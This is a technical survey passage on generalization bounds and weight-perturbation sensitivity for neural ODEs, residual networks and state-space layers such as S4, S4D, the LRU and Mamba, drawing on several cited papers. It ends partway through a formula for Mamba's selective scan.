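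The logarithmic norm cannot remove the remaining exponential because the assumptions let θ take either sign. A family that contains the decaying equation dH = −H dt therefore also contains dH = H dt, whose solutions grow exponentially. The results for recurrent models avoid the exponential by allowing only decaying models.

### From sensitivity to a generalization bound

For one fixed set of weights, the average loss over n independent examples usually differs from its expected value by at most about 1/√n times the largest possible loss. This argument doesn't apply to trained weights, because they depend on the examples and may be weights for which the average loss on those examples is far from its expected value. A safe bound therefore has to hold for all permitted weights at once.

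One way to derive a generalization bound is to cover the set of weights with balls of radius ε. The fewest balls needed is the covering number N(ε). By the union bound, the probability that the training error is far from the expected error for at least one ball's centre is at most N(ε) times the largest such probability for a single centre. Since the probability for a single centre falls exponentially with the sample size n, the factor N(ε) adds only about √(log N(ε)/n) to the bound.

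All other weights lie within ε of some centre. If C is the sensitivity constant, their outputs differ from the centre's by at most Cε, and a loss with Lipschitz constant K_ℓ differs by at most K_ℓCε. This error enters twice, once for the training loss and once for the expected loss. Apart from a term for the confidence level, the gap is therefore at most

2K_ℓCε + ℓ_max·√(2·log(2N(ε))/n),

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss. (Marion bounds an expected maximum where this sketch uses the union bound, with the same effect.)

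The covering number of the weights satisfies

log N(ε) ≤ m·log(16mR_Θ/ε) + m²K_Θ·log(4)/ε.

With m = R_Θ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this allows 160 balls for a constant weight. If the weight may also vary at a rate of up to K_Θ = 1, the number rises by a factor of 4^10, or about a million. The centres are then zigzag functions that go up or down on each of 20 short intervals, which gives 2^20 = 4^10 combinations.

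Setting ε = 1/√n leads to Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for n at least 9·max(1/(mR_Θ)², 1), the generalization gap of the trained model is at most

B·√((m + 1)·log(R_Θmn)/n) + B·m·√K_Θ/n^(1/4) + B·√(log(1/δ)/n),

B = 6K_ℓK_f·exp(K_fR_Θ)·(R_X + MR_Θ·exp(K_fR_Θ) + R_Y).

The proof of this constant again needs a lower limit on K_f, which K_f ≥ 1 supplies.

Marion attributes the slow n^(−1/4) term to the infinite-dimensional set of time-varying weights, but it also depends on the choice of radius. If the balls have radius n^(−1/3), both terms of the inequality before the theorem shrink as n^(−1/3). Dudley's entropy integral, a standard refinement, combines covers of all radii and gives n^(−1/2), because 1/√ε has a finite integral near zero. For constant weights, a smaller radius also reduces the effect of a large sensitivity constant C on the bound. With ε = 1/(C√n), C appears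 only inside a logarithm, and the exponential remains only in ℓ_max.

### Residual networks and the size of the bound

A residual network adds a correction to its state at each layer. Marion treats networks of the form

H_{k+1} = H_k + (1/L)·W_{k+1}σ(H_k),

with L layers, width d and σ(0) = 0. As L grows, such a network approaches a neural ODE, provided that the weights of successive layers are close. The theorem therefore assumes that no entry changes by more than K_W/L from one layer to the next, and that the absolute values of the entries of each matrix sum to at most R_W. With K_σ the Lipschitz constant of σ, the generalization gap is at most

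B·(d + 1)·√(log(R_Wdn)/n) + B·d²·√K_W/n^(1/4) + B·√(log(1/δ)/n),

B = 6√2·K_ℓ·max(exp(K_σR_W)/R_W, 1)·(R_X·exp(K_σR_W) + R_Y).

The number of layers, L, does not appear in the bound. An earlier bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, restated for these networks, grows as √L but depends less on the width. But if the weights are drawn independently for each layer, K_W grows in proportion to L, and the factor √L returns. When K_W = 0, every layer has the same weights, and the network is a recurrence without inputs.

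The table evaluates both theorems for 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, with every other constant set to 1.

| Model | Bound on the gap | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, one constant weight | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Neural ODE, one weight with K_Θ = 1 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Residual network, width 30, K_W = 0 | 42 | 3.7 |
| Residual network, width 30, K_W = 1 | 5,000 | 3.7 |

A bound is informative only if it is below the largest possible loss, and only the model with a single constant weight has such a bound. For the last network, the n^(−1/4) term alone would stay above that loss until there were about 2 × 10^17 examples.

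The bound is much looser for realistic weights. Marion trained residual networks of width 30 with 1,000 layers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. If the random process that generates the initial weights has unit variance, the entries of each weight matrix W have a standard deviation of 1/√30. The absolute values of its 900 entries then sum to about 131, so exp(R_W) is about 10^57. Most of this size comes from the choice of norm. The proof first bounds the growth per layer by the operator norm of W, which is about 2 at initialization, and then replaces that norm with the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Keeping the operator norm would reduce the exponential to about 7 at the start of training.

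The experiment tests a different claim, that networks whose weights vary less between layers generalize better. Over ten training runs, with measurements after each of 30 epochs (passes through the data), the generalization gap rose with the largest change in weights between successive layers. Both quantities can grow during training, so the correlation is weak evidence of a causal link.

A second test added a penalty on the differences between layers. The gap shrank, but only because the training loss rose; the test loss did not improve. Penalising the maximum difference, the quantity in the theorem, was ineffective. Marion explains that each training step then affects only the largest weights.

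### Weights inside the nonlinearity

Marion's theorem requires the right-hand side of the equation to be linear in the weights, which excludes networks with weights inside the activation function. Verma and Kumar (2025), in *Generalization Bound for a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, allow any equation z' = f(z, t, θ(t)) with f Lipschitz in the state z. They bound the solution by a constant V, which grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constant and the length of the time interval. A solution with bounded speed has bounded variation, meaning that its total movement up and down is finite. They then count the balls needed to cover all functions of time with bounded variation, apply Dudley's integral, and obtain a bound on the generalization gap that shrinks as n^(−1/2).

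The theorem needs caution because this cover contains functions of time. A generalization bound has to cover the maps from inputs to outputs, since the training set tests one map on many inputs at a single final time. Limiting movement over time does not by itself limit how much a flexible model's outputs can differ for two nearby inputs. The argument also does not use parameter sensitivity, so it does not limit the effect of changing the weights.

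The general parameter bound does not assume linearity, so it offers another way to drop that assumption. At t = 1 it gives the sensitivity constant C = (L_θ/L_x)·(exp(L_x) − 1), which can replace Proposition 2. The cover of the weights stays the same, except that m is now the number of weights.

### How the bounds depend on sequence length

A state-space model reuses its weights at every step, so a longer sequence adds no weights to cover, but it changes the sensitivity constant C. For p constant weights, log N is about p·log(C/ε), with the same three regimes as the discrete bound. If the effect of earlier states decays at a guaranteed rate for every model in the family, C levels off and log N does not depend on the sequence length T. If C grows as a power of T, log N grows as log T. If the family includes unstable models, C grows exponentially with T and log N grows in proportion to T.

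*State Space Models Are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection*, by Nishikawa and Suzuki (2024), analyses a case of logarithmic growth. Their networks alternate fully connected layers with convolutions, which compute weighted sums over the last U + 1 tokens. The weights follow a cosine and a sine wave, so a few parameters determine them for any window size U. Changing the cosine's frequency parameter by ε changes each weight by at most 2π·ε times the cosine's amplitude. The output sums over the whole window, so it can change by U + 1 times as much. The balls covering the parameter space must therefore shrink in proportion to 1/U to keep the output error fixed, which adds one log U per parameter to the logarithm of the covering number.

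Their main estimation theorem concerns the error in learning an unknown function of the sequence from n noisy examples. The function depends on only a few tokens, whose positions vary with the input. The error falls with n at the rate already known for transformers and depends on the sequence length V only through a factor of log^13 V. At V = 1,000 that factor is about 8 × 10^10, and the theorem leaves further constants unspecified, so it describes how the error scales with length but gives no usable value for a particular model. The theorem also does not cover layers such as Mamba's, whose weights depend on the input.

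Liu and Li (2024), in *From Generalization Analysis to Optimization Designs for State Space Models*, work with the memory function of a single linear layer,

ρ(s) = C·e^(As)·B,

which gives the weight of an input received s time units ago. The output at time T is the integral of ρ(T − s)·x(s), where x(s) is the input. If the inputs have mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s), the bound depends on

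ψ = sup ∫|ρ(T − s)|·σ(s) ds + sup |∫ρ(T − s)·μ(s) ds|,

where both integrals run from 0 to T and each supremum (largest value) is over the permitted weights. For a squared loss, the gap is at most (ψ + 1)² times a term of order log^(3/2)(Tn/δ)/√n. The theorem requires inputs that vary continuously and rarely take extreme values.

For ρ(s) = e^(−λs) and inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ψ = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ. With λ = 0.001, ψ is 95 at T = 100 and levels off at 1,000 on long sequences, so decay again stops the growth with length. The bound contains ψ², so a layer with ten times the memory can have a bound a hundred times as large.

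ψ depends on when the inputs arrive, unlike bounds that multiply a norm of the weights by a norm of the data. Padding a sequence with zeros at the end shrinks ψ for a decaying layer, because the effect of the inputs fades during the padding. Padding at the start leaves ψ unchanged, although the norm of the data is the same in both cases.

Liu and Li used the measure as a penalty and to rescale C before training. On synthetic sequences with the least correlation between neighbouring inputs, the untreated model had a training loss of 2.50, a test loss of 4.70 and a ψ²/√n of 46. With both changes, the figures were 0.35, 0.60 and 0.46. The measure fell along with the gap between test and training loss, but for the untreated model it was about 20 times the gap of 2.2, even without the logarithms and constants of the full bound. The less correlated sequences also had larger variance by construction,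 with a hundredfold difference between the two extremes. Since ψ includes the variance at each time but no correlations between times, the experiment shows little about the effect of correlation itself.

They also trained six-layer models on the Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six tasks with long inputs. The penalty raised the average accuracy of an S4 model from 86.89% to 87.18% and that of its diagonal version, S4D, from 86.38% to 86.82%, and it increased training time by about 10%. The penalised results are the best test accuracies among three penalty strengths, which favours the method somewhat. The theory covers one linear layer, so for these models the penalty is a heuristic inspired by the bound.

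### PAC-Bayes bounds and stability

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the cover with probability distributions over weights. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that a guarantee holds up to a small error with high probability. These bounds use a prior distribution π, fixed before seeing the data, and a posterior distribution ρ, chosen after training. The bound on the average loss of models drawn from ρ grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), the average of log(ρ/π) under ρ, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior.

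Weight perturbations enter the bound through the width of the posterior. Let the prior π and the posterior ρ be Gaussians with standard deviation s in every direction, centred on θ_0 and the trained weights θ respectively. Then KL(ρ‖π) = ‖θ − θ_0‖²/(2s²). Doubling s divides the KL term by four, but the models drawn from ρ then have noisier weights and usually a higher loss. A network whose loss stays low under larger weight errors can use a wider posterior and so has a tighter bound.

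Eringis, Leth and colleagues (2023), in *PAC-Bayes Generalisation Bounds for Dynamical Systems Including Stable RNNs*, prove such a bound for recurrent networks that learn from a single time series of N steps. For any κ > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the average long-run loss under ρ exceeds the average training loss by at most

(1/κ)·[KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + κ²G_1/N + κG_2/N].

With κ = √N, the bound shrinks as 1/√N. The constants G_1 and G_2 depend on the data and on the stability of the permitted models, but not on the number of steps. Earlier bounds for recurrent networks assumed many independent sequences of a fixed length.

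The stability conditions require the effects of a different initial state and of a past input to shrink at least as fast as τ^t, with τ < 1. A network satisfies both conditions if ‖A‖ times the Lipschitz constant of its activation function is below 1, where A multiplies the previous state. Changed weights appear only through the choice of ρ.

Stability removes the growth with length in two ways. First, it limits the error that comes from starting the model in a fixed state during training, whereas the long-run loss assumes a model that has been running indefinitely. This error is proportional to τ^t at step t, so its sum over all steps is at most a multiple of 1/(1 − τ), and its average over N steps becomes negligible as N grows. Second, stability makes the influence of old inputs on the model's state fade. Losses far apart in time are then nearly independent, provided that dependence within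 the data also fades, so new steps keep adding information. Without this fading, a single early event could affect every loss in the series.

*PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* by Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth (2026) treats linear models in more detail. All permitted models must satisfy ‖A^k‖ ≤ Mγ^k with the same M and γ < 1, so ‖A^k‖ can grow at first but must stay below a common decaying exponential. The bound shrinks as 1/√N for bounded noise. For unbounded noise with thin tails, it is larger by a factor of log N if the loss is Lipschitz and (log N)^(3/2) if the loss is quadratic.

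The constants in the generalization bound include the sum over k of ‖α(k)‖ and the sum of k·‖α(k)‖, where α(k) is the model's response to an input k steps earlier. For a scalar model with transition factor a and α(k) = a^(k−1), these sums are 1/(1 − a) and 1/(1 − a)², which equal 1,000 and 1,000,000 at a = 0.999. The second sum is also the total sensitivity of the responses to a, since the derivative of a^k is k·a^(k−1).

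This sensitivity matters again when Petreczky and colleagues move from the average over ρ to a single trained model, because they then assume that the whole sequence of responses is Lipschitz in the weights. In the scalar example, the required constant is 1/(1 − γ)² if a can be as large as γ.

With unbounded noise, another constant contains exp(196p²), where p is the product of the noise size and the gains of the data source and the model. If p is 1, the constant exceeds 10^86. Scaling the data down helps, because the exponent falls with the square of the scale, while a loss equal to the norm of the error falls only in proportion to the scale. Eringis and colleagues point out that their bound must become informative once N is large enough. But for a scalar model with a memory of 1,000 steps, the constants are on the order of a million, so N would have to be far larger than the length of most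 training series.

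## Linear time-invariant layers: S4, S4D and the Linear Recurrent Unit

If a layer is linear in its state and uses the same weights at every step, we can write an explicit formula for the effect of a weight change instead of relying on Lipschitz constants. S4, S4D and the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) all have this form. They compute the same kind of function but store and train different parameters, so a weight change of a given size changes the output more in some of them than in others.

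S4's trained parameters are the continuous-time matrices A, B and C and the timescale Δ. A is initialized to the HiPPO matrix, which is designed so that the state holds a compressed record of the past input. S4D has the same trained parameters, but its A is diagonal. The real part of each complex diagonal entry λ_j sets how fast a state variable decays, and the imaginary part sets how fast it oscillates. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (Orvieto, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists two common initializations for S4D, and every entry in both has a real part of −1/2. With Δ = 0.001, that gives a memory length of about 2,000 steps.

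The LRU comes from the same paper and is not derived from a continuous-time model. Orvieto and colleagues started from an ordinary recurrent network, which applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to the state at every step, and removed that function. Accuracy at classifying colour images, read one pixel at a time, rose from 69.9% to 72.2%. They then made the recurrence diagonal, stored its entries in an exponential form that keeps the recurrence stable, and rescaled the inputs. With these changes the network matched S4 and its relatives on the Long Range Arena.

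### Changes in A, B and C

Without input, the state at time t is exp(At)·x(0), so a change in A acts through the matrix exponential. Let A change to A + E. The product exp(A(t−s))·exp((A+E)s) equals exp(At) at s = 0 and exp((A+E)t) at s = t. Its derivative with respect to s is

exp(A(t−s))·(−A + A + E)·exp((A+E)s),

where A cancels. Integrating from 0 to t gives the matrix version of the earlier scalar formula:

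exp((A+E)t) − exp(At) = ∫₀ᵗ exp(A(t−s))·E·exp((A+E)s) ds.

To bound this, suppose that ‖exp(At)‖ ≤ κe^(−αt) at all times, with α > 0 and κ ≥ 1. The rate α describes the eventual decay, and κ allows for growth before it. Taking norms in the formula and multiplying by e^(αt) shows that g(t) = e^(αt)·‖exp((A+E)t)‖ satisfies

g(t) ≤ κ + κ‖E‖·∫₀ᵗ g(s) ds.

Grönwall's inequality then gives g(t) ≤ κ·exp(κ‖E‖t), which means that

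‖exp((A+E)t)‖ ≤ κ·e^(−(α − κ‖E‖)t).

The changed layer is therefore stable whenever κ‖E‖ < α. Putting this estimate back under the integral yields

‖exp((A+E)t) − exp(At)‖ ≤ κe^(−αt)·(e^(κ‖E‖t) − 1).

For a single state variable with A = −α and E > 0, this bound equals the exact difference. With α = 1 and E = 0.1, the difference rises to 0.039 at t = 1.05 and then decays toward zero. If μ(A) is negative, we can take κ = 1 and α = |μ(A)|, which gives the same tolerance as the logarithmic norm. The new bound also covers matrices whose solutions grow before they decay.

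The output is the integral of C·exp(A(t−s))·B·u(s), so integrating the bounds over time limits the output gap. With inputs of norm at most U and a starting state of zero, the gap never exceeds:

- ‖C̃ − C‖·‖B‖·κU/α if only C changes,
- ‖C‖·‖B̃ − B‖·κU/α if only B changes,
- ‖C‖·‖B‖·U·κ²‖E‖/(α(α − κ‖E‖)) if only A changes.

If several matrices change, we can bound the effect of changing them one at a time, using the new values of those already changed, and add the bounds. Doubling the memory doubles the bounds for B and C but roughly quadruples the bound for A. With α = 0.001 and κ, U, ‖B‖ and ‖C‖ all equal to 1, a change of 0.0001 in B or C shifts the output by at most 0.1, while the same change in A can shift it by 111.

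If the input is constant during each step, zero-order hold reproduces the continuous state exactly, so these bounds also apply to a layer that uses zero-order hold. Changing Δ is equivalent to multiplying A and B by the same factor, so it alters how quickly the state responds but not the level −A⁻¹B that the state eventually reaches under a constant input of 1.

The LRU works with the discrete matrix directly. If ‖A^k‖ ≤ κr^k with r < 1, the same steps give

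‖(A+E)^k − A^k‖ ≤ κ·((r + κ‖E‖)^k − r^k),

and the stability condition becomes κ‖E‖ < 1 − r.

### Why long memory is sensitive

For the recurrence x_t = a·x_{t−1} + u_t with an input of 1 at every step, the state settles at 1/(1 − a). Moving a from 0.9 to 0.9005 raises this level from 10 to about 10.05. Moving it from 0.999 to 0.9995, a change of the same size, raises the level from 1,000 to 2,000. In general the level changes by

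(ã − a)/((1 − a)(1 − ã)),

so what matters is the size of the change relative to the distance from 1. As in the earlier examples, the difference emerges slowly: after 100 steps, the states for 0.999 and 0.9995 are only 2.5% apart.

A constant input is the worst case only for variables that don't oscillate. To treat the others, we can split an input into sine waves. In the long run, a linear layer multiplies each wave by a complex number that depends on its frequency ω. This number is the transfer function,

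G(iω) = C(iωI − A)⁻¹B.

If we measure each signal by the square root of its total energy, the gain from the input to the output gap is the largest value of |G − G̃| over all frequencies.

A theorem in Yu, Mahoney and Erichson (2024), in *HOPE for a Robust Parameterization of Long-memory State Space Models*, bounds this gain for diagonal layers. It concerns changed weights directly. Suppose that each of the n entries λ_j moves by at most δ_A, which is at most half the slowest decay rate, and that each product b_j·c_j of input and output weights changes by at most δ_B and by no more than its own size. Then

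|G − G̃| ≤ 4n·δ_A·max(|b_j·c_j|/|Re λ_j|²) + n·δ_B·max(1/|Re λ_j|).

The powers of the decay rate match those derived above. Yu and colleagues also construct changes whose effects reach each term of the bound without its leading factor of 4n or n, so the dependence on the decay rate is unavoidable.

The factor 4n can make the bound much larger than the true worst case. One example is a layer with 64 state variables, S4D's evenly spaced starting values λ_j = −1/2 + iπj, and all products b_j·c_j equal to 1. For a small change δ in every entry, variable j alters G(iω) by at most δ/|iω − λ_j|², which is 4δ at the variable's own frequency. The other 63 variables together add at most 0.33δ there, because they respond mainly at their own frequencies. The true worst case is therefore about 4.3δ, and the theorem's bound of 1,024δ is about 240 times larger.

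A small relative error in an oscillating variable's frequency can greatly change its response. The fastest of these 64 variables has a frequency of about 201 and a decay rate of 0.5. A 1% error shifts the frequency by about 2, four times the decay rate, and changes the response at the original frequency by 97% of its original value. A 0.1% error changes it by 37%.

Large weights that cancel each other also make the output sensitive to small changes. For example, two state variables with λ_1 = −1 and λ_2 = −1.001 and with products of 1,000 and −1,000 have a combined response to a constant input of 1 of 1,000 − 999.001, or about 1. Moving λ_1 to −1.001, a change of 0.1%, reduces the response to zero. This sensitivity can be seen from the products in the theorem, but not from the size of the output or the memory length.

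Yu and colleagues added random changes to the imaginary part of A, sized at 0.1% and 1% of the original matrix, and recorded the Hankel singular values, which measure how strongly independent patterns in past inputs affect future outputs. If only a few of these values are large, a layer with fewer state variables could do nearly the same job. One system, fitted to random frequency responses, had small decay rates and large products, and it lost many of its large singular values. A system that started from the HiPPO matrix was much less sensitive. But the singular values do not show whether the output stayed the same, since a layer can keep all of them while its responses move to different frequencies.

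### Non-normal matrices

Decay rates alone settle the matter only when A is diagonal or, more generally, normal. A matrix is normal if it commutes with its conjugate transpose (AA* = A*A), which means that it has perpendicular eigenvectors. For such matrices κ = 1. The matrix

A = [[−1, 100], [0, −1]]

is far from normal. Both its eigenvalues are −1, but adding 0.01 to the lower-left entry moves them to 0 and −2, because (λ + 1)² then equals 100 × 0.01 = 1. The layer no longer forgets, and any larger change of the same sign makes it unstable. If A were −1 times the identity matrix, a change of norm 0.01 could move an eigenvalue by only 0.01.

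The exponential shows where the sensitivity comes from:

exp(At) = e^(−t)·[[1, 100t], [0, 1]].

A disturbance of size 1 in the second variable grows to about 37 in the first variable before it decays. The changed entry feeds this amplified signal back into the second variable, and at 0.01 the feedback is just strong enough to keep the signal from decaying.

No finite κ works with α = 1, since the factor 100t has no upper limit. With α = 0.5, the smallest valid κ is 73.6, and the condition κ‖E‖ < α guarantees stability for every change of norm below 0.0068. The smallest change that removes stability has norm 1/‖A⁻¹‖, just under 0.01, which is about 1.5 times that bound. The Euclidean logarithmic norm μ is +49, so it gives no guarantee. Measuring the second variable in units a hundred times smaller lowers μ to −1/2 but multiplies any change in the lower-left entry by 100, so this method guarantees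 stability for changes in that entry below 0.005.

If A has a full set of eigenvectors, we can make them the columns of a matrix V and take κ to be its condition number, ‖V‖·‖V⁻¹‖, which is large when the eigenvectors are nearly parallel. This choice is convenient, but it can make the bound far too pessimistic, as it does for the HiPPO matrix.

### The HiPPO matrix and its diagonalisation

In the most common version, the entry in row j and column k of the HiPPO matrix is −√((2j−1)(2k−1)) below the diagonal, −j on it and zero above it. With this matrix, the state stores the coefficients of the input history's expansion in Legendre polynomials. Since the matrix is triangular, its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, −1, −2, …, −n.

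Yu, Nigmetov and colleagues (2023) study the difficulty of diagonalising this matrix in *Robustifying State-space Models for Long Sequences via Approximate Diagonalization*. The condition number of its eigenvectors grows exponentially with n, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't produce a usable diagonal form for a moderately large layer. If κ is this condition number, the guaranteed tolerance α/κ is also exponentially small.

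The logarithmic norm gives a far better bound. The average of the HiPPO matrix and its transpose is −½I − ½vvᵀ, where v is the vector with entries √(2j−1). Its largest eigenvalue is −1/2 for every n ≥ 2, so we can take κ = 1 and α = 1/2. A change of norm below 1/2 may still move the eigenvalues a long way, but they cannot reach the imaginary axis, so the layer stays stable for every such n.

S4D avoids the bad eigenvectors by dropping the term −½vvᵀ from the HiPPO matrix. The remaining matrix is normal, and all its eigenvalues have real part −1/2. S4D also halves B. With n state variables, the dropped term has norm n²/2, which for n = 64 is 2,048, about 4,000 times the guaranteed tolerance. No bound based on that norm can therefore explain why S4D performs nearly as well as S4.

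An exact comparison of the transfer functions does explain it. Yu and colleagues prove that for a fixed, sufficiently smooth input, the difference between the two layers' outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the agreement is not uniform over inputs, because S4D's response has a narrow spike at a frequency that grows like n², and the spike's height does not shrink as n increases.

The spikes caused visible errors when both models were trained to read the frequency and amplitude of a sine wave. The training frequencies went up to 80, and S4D had a spike near 83. Above 80, S4D's amplitude estimates fell below −4, although the true amplitudes were between 0 and 1. S4 extrapolated much better. In an image test, S4D lost accuracy when 10% noise was added at the spike frequencies. These experiments change the input, not the weights, but they show where the change from S4 to S4D altered the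 layer's function.

As an alternative, the same paper proposes "perturb-then-diagonalize", which adds a matrix E to the HiPPO matrix and diagonalises the sum. The computed eigenvalues need not resemble the original ones, as long as they reproduce a matrix close to the original. If ‖E‖ ≤ ε and B and C have norm 1 in the original coordinates, Yu and colleagues bound the change in the transfer function by

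(2·ln n + 4)·ε

plus a term of order √(log n)·ε². For 64 state variables the first part is 12.3ε. With κ = 1 and α = 1/2, the bound for a change in A derived above gives 4ε/(1 − 2ε) whenever ε < 1/2. To first order this is a third as large. It also does not grow with n and has no unspecified remainder.

Neither guarantee covers the changes that work best in practice. Accuracy on the image task peaked when ‖E‖ was between 1% and 100% of the norm of the HiPPO matrix. For 64 state variables, that norm is at least 2,048, so even a 1% change has a norm of at least 20, far above the tolerance of 1/2. A larger E improves the conditioning of the eigenvectors. By a theorem the paper quotes, some E of 10% relative size brings their condition number below about 22,500 for n = 64, whereas without E it grows exponentially with n.

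With E limited to 10%, the method averaged 86.58% on the Long Range Arena, compared with 84.89% for S4D and 86.09% for S4. All these models were trained after the change, so the scores measure how good a starting point the perturbed matrix is, not how changing a trained model's weights by 10% would affect it.

### Exponential parametrisation and input normalisation

The stored number need not be the transition factor itself. The LRU stores a number ν and computes the magnitude of the transition factor as

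a = exp(−exp(ν)),

which lies between 0 and 1 for every real ν. A shift of s in ν multiplies the decay rate −ln a by e^s. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models at Every Sequence Length*, prove an inequality for such a rescaling, which here reads

|ã − a| ≤ |e^s − 1|·(1 − a).

A shift of 0.01 therefore moves a by at most about 1% of its distance from 1, however long the memory is. Moving a from 0.999 to 0.9995 takes a shift of −0.69.

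Rounding ν does less damage than rounding a directly. For a = 0.999, ν is −6.907. An 8-bit grid from −8 to just below 8 has steps of 1/16, so ν rounds to −6.9375. The transition factor becomes 0.99903, and a constant input of 1 drives the state to about 1,031 instead of 1,000. In the earlier example, rounding 0.999 directly to 8 bits gave a factor of 1 and a state that grew without limit. S4D gets similar protection when it trains the real parts of A on a logarithmic scale. As before, the protection disappears if the hardware rounds the transition factor itself.

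Zucchet and Orvieto analyse input normalisation, which multiplies the input by γ = √(1 − a²). This keeps the root-mean-square state at 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The table gives the root-mean-square derivative of the state with respect to the stored parameter, computed from their formulas with γ held fixed.

| Factor a | Stored a, plain input | Stored a, normalised input | Stored ν, normalised input |
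|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 7.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 71 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 15,800 | 710 | 0.71 |

With normalisation alone, the derivative still grows in proportion to the memory length. The exponential form removes this growth because the derivative of a with respect to ν shrinks in proportion to 1 − a.

The result depends on the inputs being uncorrelated. If neighbouring inputs have a correlation of 0.99 that decays geometrically with distance, the normalised state at a = 0.999 has a root-mean-square size of 13 instead of 1, and the derivative with respect to ν is 9.9 instead of 0.71. For a constant input of 1, the state reaches 45. A worst-case guarantee must cover such inputs, so normalising for the average case does not give a bound independent of memory length. Zero-order hold scales the input by 1 − a instead of √(1 − a²), apart from a factor that depends on the weights. This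 stops a constant input from accumulating, but shrinks the response to uncorrelated inputs as the memory grows.

Complex transition factors have an angle as well as a magnitude, and the exponential form doesn't reduce the state's sensitivity to the angle. With normalised, uncorrelated inputs and a magnitude of 0.999, the state's derivative with respect to the angle is about 710, a thousand times its derivative with respect to ν. An angle error of 0.001 radians therefore changes the state by about 70% of its typical size. Zucchet and Orvieto show that keeping this sensitivity constant would require the angle's parametrisation to depend on the magnitude, which makes learning harder when the weights are far from their optimum. The angles of an LRU's slowest-decaying variables therefore need the most precision when the weights are rounded.

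HOPE replaces A, B and C altogether. It stores the first n values of the layer's response to a single input pulse, h_0, …, h_{n−1}, on a reference time grid. The transfer function is linear in these values, so changing them to h̃ changes it by at most

√n·‖h − h̃‖.

This global bound on changed weights contains no decay rate. For n = 64 the factor is 8, and an equal shift in all 64 values attains it. When Yu and colleagues repeated their test with random changes of 0.1% and 1%, the singular values hardly moved.

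The drawback is that the memory has a fixed length. On the reference grid, the response is zero after n steps, though it need not decay before then. A smaller Δ makes the window cover more inputs. A layer with a decaying response has no such cutoff, so a small error in its decay rate can change the contribution of arbitrarily distant inputs.

### Sensitivity of the function and difficulty of training

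A layer can be sensitive without being hard to train. Zucchet and Orvieto separate sensitivity from training difficulty with a teacher–student task, where one linear recurrent network learns to reproduce another's outputs. They examine the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. When the student matches the teacher exactly, the Hessian contains only products of first-order sensitivities, so its large eigenvalues correspond to the weight changes that affect the output most.

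They compared a student with a full recurrent matrix and one with a complex diagonal matrix, each with four hidden units, for a teacher whose eigenvalues had magnitudes near 0.99. The two students' Hessian eigenvalues were almost the same, so both were about equally sensitive to their worst weight changes. But these changes involved only a few weights in the diagonal network and many in the full network. The optimiser, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so in the diagonal network it could take small steps for the few sensitive weights and larger ones elsewhere. In the full network it had to take small steps almost everywhere.

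This difference had a large effect on learning. In a bigger experiment, the teacher had 10 hidden units and the students 64, and each student trained for 10,000 steps on sequences of length 300. As the teacher's memory grew, the full linear network came to perform much worse than the LRU, although the LRU had a tenth as many parameters. The researchers then changed the full network into the LRU in stages. Restricting the recurrent matrix to small blocks along its diagonal produced most of the improvement, before they added input normalisation or the exponential form.

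That ranking may not hold for larger networks. Adding hidden units, or bringing the eigenvalues closer together, spreads the sensitive directions over more weights and makes Adam's adjustments less effective. Zucchet and Orvieto suggest this explains why Orvieto's earlier experiments showed a larger benefit from the exponential form.

They also measured gradients in untrained four-block networks for next-word prediction. In a plain complex diagonal network, the gradients of all weights grew with the memory length, and those of the recurrent weights grew fastest. In the LRU, only the gradients of the angles grew with the memory length, as the theory predicts. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers, kept the plain network's total gradient under control. But it probably also suppressed the learning signal for state variables with short memory, so the total gradient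 can look well behaved even when the gradients of different weights are unbalanced.

Training is a large weight change, and it can damage a layer whose function is fragile. Yu and colleagues trained four-layer S4D models on the image task, with 512 linear systems of 64 state variables each. After ten passes through the data, only 28% of the Hankel singular values still exceeded 1% of the largest in the models that started from random frequency responses, compared with 88% in those that started from HiPPO. The randomly initialized models performed better when A, B and C stayed frozen at their starting values, while the HiPPO models performed better when these were trained.

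The usual remedy is a lower learning rate for the sensitive weights. In these experiments, A had a learning rate of 0.001 and most other weights had 0.01, as did HOPE's stored responses. HOPE averaged 87.85% on the Long Range Arena, three points above the published S4D result. HOPE also changes the shape of the memory and the number of parameters, so we can't tell from the score how much lower sensitivity helped.

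Lower learning rates and Adam's adjustments protect a model only while it trains. Rounding a finished model moves each weight by an amount that depends on the number format, regardless of how sensitive the model is to that weight. The diagonal student, which trained easily, would be about as vulnerable to the worst rounding error of a given Euclidean size as the full one, which trained badly. By contrast, the exponential form still helps after training if the rounding is applied to ν.

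## Mamba's selective layer: weights that set the time step

A Mamba layer computes its timescale Δ_t from each input, so its memory length changes from step to step. The same layer can hold its state almost unchanged for hundreds of steps and then replace nearly all of it in a single step. Changing the weights that produce Δ_t shifts every transition factor by an amount that depends on the input, so the formulas for linear time-invariant layers do not apply.

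### The selective scan

A Mamba block normalises its input and projects it onto a larger number of channels. It then mixes each channel with its own recent values in a short convolution and applies the SiLU function, z·sigmoid(z), to give u_t. Further projections compute Δ_t, B_t and C_t from u_t for the recurrence, which is called the selective scan. A parallel path computes a gate, which multiplies the scan's output before a final projection. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (Cevaal, de Jong and Lazar, 2026) writes out the block's operations in matrix form.

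The matrix A does not depend on the input. It is diagonal with negative entries, so the scan splits into independent scalar recurrences, one for each pair of channel and state variable. Humphries and Midgley call them cells. From here on, let λ > 0 be the decay rate of one cell, which is the absolute value of its entry in A, and let h_t be its state. Zero-order hold gives

h_t = a_t·h_{t−1} + (1 − a_t)·c_t,

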